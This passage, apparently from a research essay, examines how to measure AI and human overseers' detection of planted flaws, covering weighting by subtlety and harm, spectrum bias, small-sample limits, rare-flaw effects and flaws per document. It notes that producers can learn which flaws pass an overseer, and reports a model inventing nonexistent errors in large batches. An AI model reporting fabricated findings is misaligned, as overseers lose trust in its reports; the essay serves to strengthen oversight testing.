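Without sorting errors by difficulty, the formula gives about 1,706 errors when there are 2,000. With sorting, the estimates for easy and medium errors are exactly right, because the example uses the expected overlaps, but there is no estimate for hard errors. According to the report, the total can still be calculated if the shares of easy, medium and hard errors are known in advance. For example, if 60% of all errors are easy, 1,200 easy errors imply 2,000 in total. But those shares are most of what the method is meant to find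 out.

### Weighting error types by how often reviewers miss them

Litvak suggests a similar correction for AI peer review. To estimate how common each type of error is in real papers, researchers would run the best reviewing system, or all the systems together, on a random sample of papers and count the reported errors of each type. They would then adjust each count for the errors the systems probably missed. If the systems catch only 10% of some type, the true number is probably ten times the reported one.

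Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false-negative rate, but his example uses the inverse of the detection rate. If the detection rate is 10%, its inverse is 10, while the false-negative rate is 90% and its inverse is about 1.1.

Suppose the systems report 30 arithmetic errors and 5 missing disclosures, and that they catch 60% of planted arithmetic errors and 10% of planted missing disclosures. The corrected counts are 30 / 0.6 = 50 and 5 / 0.1 = 50, so the two types are equally common, though the systems reported six times as many arithmetic errors. As with error seeding, this holds only if the systems catch natural errors of each type as often as planted ones.

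The method fails for any type of error that no system catches. The number of reported errors and the detection rate are both zero, so dividing one by the other gives no estimate, and there may be no such errors or thousands of them. Litvak acknowledges this and concludes that the method probably won't work yet.

This method also works poorly for error types that the systems rarely catch. Litvak planted 100 errors across 62 categories, so most category detection rates would rest on one or two errors. False alarms would distort the estimates further, since at a detection rate of 10%, each false complaint would add ten nonexistent errors.

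Researchers need another way to count the types of flaw that reviewers cannot see. They could compare a sample of papers with their preregistered study plans, which would reveal unreported measures, or rerun the analyses on the original data. These checks are slow, but a small random sample would be enough to estimate roughly how common such errors are.

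## Which mix of easy and hard flaws gives a fair estimate

An overseer's overall detection rate is an average, so it depends on how many of the flaws in the test are easy. If *d(s)* is the detection rate at subtlety level *s*, and *w(s)* is the weight that the average gives to that level, the overall rate is:

R = Σ w(s) d(s), where the weights add up to 1

In an ordinary test, the weights are the shares of planted flaws at each level of subtlety. The table applies three sets of weights to the detection rates of the two overseers from earlier whose curves crossed. Overseer A caught 98% of obvious flaws, 80% of middling ones and 20% of subtle ones, and B caught 85%, 75% and 55%.

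| Obvious / middling / subtle | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| One third each | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The overseers are the same in every row, but A does better in the first row and B does better in the other two. If 30% of flaws are middling, A does better as long as fewer than about 22% are subtle.

There are four main answers to the question of which weights to use.

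### Match the mix met in practice

1. A test should predict how many of the flaws in real work the overseer will catch.
2. That number depends on how common each level of flaw is in real work.
3. The weights should therefore be the shares found in real work.

This answer is appealing because it gives *R* a plain meaning, the expected share of real flaws caught. One way to apply it is to use real flaws. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) introduces CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 code-review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two large industrial ones, each built around a bug from the project's history. In its tests, AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that combined different kinds of edit and on changes meant to fix other bugs, so a test made of small, tidy changes would overstate their detection rate even if it had the right mix of bugs.

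The main objection is that nobody knows the real shares of easy and hard flaws. CRBugBench, for example, includes only bugs that a human reviewer pointed out and a programmer later dealt with, so subtle bugs are probably rarer in it than in real code.

Rough shares may often be enough to choose between overseers. Someone choosing between A and B needs to know only whether subtle flaws make up more or less than 22% of the total. Rough shares are less useful for predicting misses. If the true mix is 50/30/20 instead of 60/30/10, overseer A misses 23% of flaws instead of 15%.

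### Weight by harm

People check work to prevent harm, and some flaws do far more harm than others. If both statements are true, each flaw should count in proportion to the harm it would do. With *h(s)* as the average harm from an uncaught flaw in group *s*, the share of harm prevented is:

H = Σ w(s) h(s) d(s) / Σ w(s) h(s)

Here the groups are severity levels instead of subtlety levels. Suppose 90% of flaws are minor and the overseer catches 95% of them, while 10% are serious and it catches 40% of those. It catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 89.5% of all flaws. If a serious flaw does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the share of harm prevented is:

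(0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.40) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 4.855 / 10.9 ≈ 45%

An overseer that catches nine flaws in ten therefore prevents less than half of the harm.

The obvious objection is that the 100 is a guess. Estimates of harm also depend on whether people imagine the worst outcome or the usual one, as the hospital teams that scored antibiotic failures showed. Other ratios give these results:

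| Harm of a serious flaw relative to a minor one | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 40.5% |

The result changes a lot as the severity ratio rises from 1 to 100 but hardly at all above that, because it is already close to its minimum, the 40% detection rate for serious flaws. If an experimenter is sure only that serious flaws are hundreds of times worse, they can skip the weighting and report the detection rate for serious flaws.

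A harder problem is that weighting flaws by severity puts nearly all the weight on a few of them. If the testbed contains only a dozen serious flaws, the estimate of harm prevented is about as uncertain as a detection rate based on a dozen flaws.

### Test only severe flaws that are hard to see

The first two answers assume that the mix of flaws will stay the same. But whoever produces the work may learn, even unintentionally, which flaws pass. A contractor who has to redo whatever the inspector rejects will stop making the mistakes the inspector notices, but will hear nothing about the others. Over time, more of the remaining flaws will be ones the inspector misses, so the past mix is a poor guide to the future one. On this view, the number to report is the detection rate for severe flaws at the hardest level.

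*R* is a weighted average of the detection rates at each level, so it can't fall below the lowest of those rates, however the mix changes. That minimum is 0.20 for overseer A and 0.55 for B. It holds only for the kinds of flaw in the test, and only if the flaws within each level don't also become harder.

The main objection is that the floor gives little information about ordinary work. Someone who wants a check for careless slips would reject A because of its 0.20, although A is the better overseer for that job. Every overseer may also score near zero on a test made only of very hard flaws, in which case the test can't rank them.

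A defender of the floor can reply that it is meant to be a safety margin, and that an experimenter can report it beside an estimate for ordinary work. Including some slightly easier severe flaws would solve the ranking problem. The argument for the floor is much weaker if the producer of the work never learns what the overseer caught.

### Sample every level equally and publish the curve

The argument for publishing the whole detection curve is that the right weights for easy and hard flaws depend on how people will use the overseer, and the experimenter can't know all the uses. On this view, the experimenter should measure detection equally well at every level of difficulty and leave the weights to the reader.

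Zubeldia and colleagues planted the same number of errors at each level in their test of AI peer reviewers. They acknowledge that their errors may not match the natural distribution. The total they published for each system gives each level about a third of the weight, which is also a choice of mix.

Readers can reweight such results when the researchers publish rates for each group. Zubeldia and colleagues reweighted their results for citation errors, because a larger share of the errors in machine learning than in astrophysics could be recognised from general knowledge. When they applied the astrophysics proportions to machine learning, its detection rate fell from 47.4% to 39.6%.

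Reporting a curve for each overseer can leave people who have to approve or buy one without a clear choice, because two curves that cross don't rank the overseers. Many readers will average the points themselves, which unintentionally brings back equal weights. Defenders of curves can reply that when curves cross, the better overseer depends on the work, and that a single number would hide this.

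Switching to a different summary statistic doesn't stop the score from depending on the test set. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that some readers take as a measure of a judge's reliability. An AI judge that marked short answers against checklists, with errors in 4.72% of its verdicts, scored 0.5223, while error-free marking of the same answers scored 0.5231. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu recommends printing an error-free marker's score beside the judge's, so that readers can see how much of the judge's score comes from the test set.

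The first three answers differ only in how they weight the same detection rates. A reader who has the rate for each combination of subtlety and severity can calculate all three totals, but can't recover the rates from a single total. It therefore makes sense to publish the rates and add one or two totals with their weights stated, even though the fourth answer rules out single numbers.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

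Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A diagnostic test has a sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and a specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein reported in 1978 that both could differ between groups of patients, for instance with the severity or location of the disease. Advanced disease is generally easier to detect than early disease, so a test looks better when researchers try it on advanced cases, an effect called spectrum bias.

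The effect also appears outside hospitals. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* reviews studies of police officers trained to recognise drug use. In one laboratory experiment, for every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate with people who had taken a lower dose. The accuracy figures the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

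How patients enter a study can have the same effect without anyone choosing severe cases. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, people who come to a clinic with symptoms tend to carry more of the bacteria that the tests look for, so sensitivity may be substantially lower when health workers screen a whole community. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. (A percentage couldn't rise that much, so the figure presumably compares odds.)

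The bias can enter through the healthy people too. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* demonstrates this with a random population sample tested for COVID antibodies. The researchers deleted the 241 people with borderline results and analysed the 615 who were clearly positive or clearly negative. Experimenters do something similar when they remove every planted flaw that an auditor finds debatable. Removing them is reasonable because some aren't real flaws, but the remaining set may be more clear-cut than the work an overseer will meet.

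Changing the test setting can lower one measure of accuracy while raising another. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity but higher specificity where the disease is rare. An overseer moved from error-ridden drafts to polished ones might likewise miss a larger share of the flaws and raise fewer false alarms.

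Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a figure from one group of patients is correct for that group and misleads only when someone applies it to another. Likewise, Overseer A's detection rate of 0.85 is correct for a 60/30/10 mix of flaws but badly wrong for a 10/30/60 mix.

Medicine has adopted something close to the fourth answer. STARD, a set of reporting standards for diagnostic studies, recommended that researchers report how accuracy varies between subgroups. Other researchers have argued that accuracy depends on too many factors to be predictable at all.

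The parallel with disease is limited because severe cases of most diseases are also the visible ones, whereas a planted flaw can be severe and hard to see, like the 60 excluded patients in the invented drug trial. A testbed will overstate an overseer's ability if too many of its flaws are obvious, but not necessarily if too many are severe.

### Plant in one mix, weight by another

The planted flaws don't need the same mix of easy and hard cases as the flaws the estimate is about. Planting more flaws at one difficulty level makes the detection rate for that level more precise, and the rates can then be weighted to match whichever mix the overall estimate should describe. Survey researchers do the same when they interview extra people from a small minority and then weight that group's answers by its true share of the population.

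Suppose an experimenter can plant at most 200 flaws and wants estimates for the overseer that catches 95% of minor flaws and 40% of serious ones. The table compares two designs, assuming a serious flaw does 100 times the harm of a minor one. The margins are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Quantity | True value | Margin with 180 minor, 20 serious | Margin with 100 of each |
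|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws caught | 95% | ±3 | ±4 |
| Serious flaws caught | 40% | ±21 | ±10 |
| All flaws caught, weighted 90/10 | 89.5% | ±3.6 | ±4.0 |
| Share of harm prevented | 45% | ±20 | ±9 |

Planting extra serious flaws halves the uncertainty about harm and barely increases the uncertainty about the overall rate. The experimenter must then reweight the results, because the overseer catches 67.5% of the planted flaws in the second design, and that figure describes only the testbed.

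For someone who cares only about harm, the best mix is about 192 serious flaws and 8 minor ones. But a rate measured on 8 minor flaws would be nearly useless to a reader who weights the two kinds differently, so an even split is a sensible compromise.

Reweighting assumes that the planted flaws in each group are as hard to find as the natural ones, which the comparisons of planted and real bugs put in doubt. It also assumes that an overseer's detection rate within a group doesn't depend on how many clean items or flaws of other kinds the test contains, though for people it often does.

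### What a dozen flaws can show

A judge can catch every flaw in a small group and still have a substantial miss rate. In the clinical study by Ghafouri, five of the six AI judges missed none of the 12 most dangerous faults. If the trials are independent, a judge with a true miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)¹² chance of missing none of them. This chance is still 5% when *m* is 22%, so at 95% confidence a perfect score is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 22%.

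| Flaws tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ghafouri reports an interval of 0% to 0% for those five judges. The study calculated its intervals by resampling the observed results, and resampling a set with no misses can never produce a miss. Taken literally, the interval would mean that the judges were certain to catch such faults.

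Even 22% is optimistic, because nine of the 12 faults were tenfold overdoses. The test is closer to nine trials of one kind of fault and three of others than to 12 trials of dangerous faults in general. The five judges together gave 60 verdicts without a miss, but those verdicts all concern the same 12 faults, so the pooled result is little evidence of how judges would do on other faults.

Running an overseer again on the same flaws has a similar weakness. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several AI code-review pipelines three times each on eight cases with planted defects. One pipeline found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If all the runs were independent, a difference this large would have a 0.017 probability of arising by chance, which many researchers would call significant. But in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and pipeline, all three runs succeeded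 or all three failed. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units of analysis, the probability rose to 0.0625 and the result was no longer significant.

Kwon estimates that settling the question would take 12 to 25 cases and that more runs wouldn't help. For a planted-flaw test with a fixed budget, writing new severe flaws is usually better than repeating runs on existing ones.

### Clean items are part of the mix

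A testbed's share of clean items affects how trustworthy the overseer's warnings look. If *p* is the share of items that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of clean items that the overseer flags, then:

share of warnings that are real = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

Ghafouri calculated that 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. The table extends this to other shares of faulty runs, using a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6% per clean run. These rates reproduce Ghafouri's two results.

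| Share of runs that are faulty | Real warnings per 10,000 runs | False warnings per 10,000 runs | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| 1.5% | 128 | 256 | 33% |
| 5% | 425 | 247 | 63% |
| 25% | 2,125 | 195 | 92% |
| 68% (the testbed) | 5,806 | 82 | 99% |

The last row comes from the study's 416 faulty and 193 correct runs. Almost every warning in the test was right, but most would be wrong in a hospital where 1% of runs were faulty.

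The realistic share of faulty runs depends on which runs the judge reads. A rule-based checker found a broken rule in 25% of the 1,260 unaltered agent runs, but in only 1.5% of the 587 that the benchmark's grader had accepted. A judge that reads every run would see faults far more often than one that reads only accepted runs. These natural faults differ from the planted ones, so the 85% may not apply to them.

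Software testbeds often contain a far higher share of flawed work than real projects do. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents repair defects, uses 30 proposed code changes, 25 of them flawed. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 of the 97,347 changes (12.2%) merged into the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced a bug. The true share is probably higher, since some bugs are never found. These changes had passed code review and testing, so a reviewer who sees changes before they are merged would see a higher share of flawed ones.

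A test of repair needs defects to repair, so it's reasonable for 83% of its items to be flawed. That share becomes a problem if a reader uses the results to estimate what proportion of warnings will be real. Someone who knows the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* can calculate that proportion for any share of flawed work, but five clean items are too few to measure *f*. An overseer that raises no false alarms on five clean items could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

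Clean items also differ in how suspicious they look. In Mahmud's chip-design test, reviewers rejected 55% of the correct modules in the hard subset, far more than in the full set. The false-alarm rate is therefore also an average weighted by the mix of items, and a testbed whose clean items all look obviously correct will understate it.

### Rare flaws and human attention

People searching for rare objects miss them more often than people searching for common ones, even when the objects are equally visible. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Studies have also found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

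Observers may be worse at seeing rare targets, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by measuring sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell targets from other things, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes". Suppose an observer with a neutral criterion catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of clean images. If the observer becomes more cautious but no less able, the rates might fall to 58% and 4%.

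*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each set a condition with rare targets (usually 2% to 5% of images) against one with targets in about half the images. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "no target" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

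Observers shifted more when they learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect for jobs in which people seldom find out what they missed.

People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers then looked at fewer objects per image and declared images clear more quickly.

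A human reviewer will probably detect a larger share of flaws in a planted-flaw test where half the documents are flawed than in a job where one in a hundred is. Reweighting can't correct for this because the detection rates themselves change. If the realistic share of flawed documents is 1%, a test needs 10,000 documents to include 100 flawed ones. A smaller test could use two shares, such as 50% and 10%, to see whether the detection rate falls at the lower one.

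An AI model that reads each document in a separate session can't learn how rare flaws are, so it should not have this problem unless its instructions reveal how rare they are. Comparing people and AI on a testbed full of flaws may therefore make people look better than they would in practice.

Planting flaws in real work can change how people search. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary trials, and false alarms remained rare.

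In a further experiment with two possible targets, the benefit was mainly for the target that appeared more often in the planted trials. Planted flaws might therefore make reviewers more attentive to the kinds of flaw the inserter writes but help little with other kinds. Realism also matters. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected threats look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible placement.

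Other attempts have been less successful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

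Telling reviewers which flaws matter most may help them find rare, severe ones. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when the targets with higher rewards were the less frequent ones, frequency had the stronger effect. Telling reviewers to concentrate on severe flaws is therefore unlikely to make up fully for their rarity.

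### How many flaws to put in one document

Planting several flaws in each document saves money because the overseer gets several results from one reading. Fang and colleagues tested their reviewer on 115 papers with one planted error each, while Zubeldia and colleagues put four in each copy and Litvak put ten in each paper.

One flaw may affect whether another is detected. In the 1960s, radiologists suspected that a doctor who has found one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. The versions of each photograph were identical except that they contained an easy face, a hard one or both.

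| Hard face found | When alone | Beside an easy face |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people without medical training | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The untrained participants also gave up sooner after finding an easy face. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one. Participants who searched longer after a find lost less accuracy. All of them had a time limit averaging 30 seconds a photograph, which may have encouraged them to move on.

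Early stopping is only part of the explanation. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports that when researchers first timed radiologists to test this, the radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Finding one abnormality may also prime people to look for similar ones, or use up some of their attention.

The usual way of calculating the effect can show one where none exists. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, give an example in which people find target A 65% of the time and target B 90% of the time, and finding one has no influence on finding the other. They find both in 58.5% of images with two targets, and B comes first in 80% of those, or 46.8% of all two-target images. They find only B in 31.5%. The usual method counts only images in which B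 came first, and gives a rate for A of 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.315), or about 60%. The five-point drop arises only because the method discards the cases in which A was easy enough to find first. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this and still found their effect.

The equivalent mistake in a planted-flaw test would be to count only reviews that mention the obvious flaw before the subtle one. A test can avoid this by comparing reviews of the same subtle flaw with and without the obvious one present, whatever the order of the comments.

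There is less evidence on AI overseers. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) reports that models did much worse at debugging code with several bugs than code with one. But a model had to identify the correct set of bugs, and a model with a 70% chance of finding each bug, independently of the others, would find all four bugs in a program only 24% of the time. Part of the drop would therefore occur even if the bugs had no effect on each other.

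In the peer-review test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the severity of the other errors in a copy made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer caught a given error, and a reviewer that caught one error in a paper was hardly more likely to catch another. But every altered copy had four errors, so the test didn't include errors planted alone. Testing them one at a time would take 12 copies of each paper instead of three, and the researchers estimated that doing this for just five papers would cost about as much as their whole astrophysics benchmark.

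The amount of material per session can matter more than the number of flaws. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro searched for 180 planted errors in 60 documents. It found 50% when it read documents one at a time and 60% in small batches, but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real. In large batches it found 2.8% and reported errors that weren't in any document, such as a "quantum-powered toaster". An overseer tested on single documents and then used on large batches could perform far worse than it did in the test.

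The number of flaws also affects verdicts on whole documents. Suppose an overseer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each serious flaw and rejects a document if it notices at least one. It will reject 30% of documents with one serious flaw and 76% of those with four. A testbed with four serious flaws per document would make this overseer look fairly reliable, though it accepts 70% of documents with a single serious flaw.

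An experimenter measuring detection rates per flaw can use fewer documents by planting several flaws in each, and still check whether the flaws affect one another's detection. A random sample of the flaws, say one in five, can also appear alone, each in an extra copy of its document. If the overseer catches those flaws more often when they are alone, the main results understate its detection rate for documents with a single flaw, and the difference is a rough estimate of by how much.
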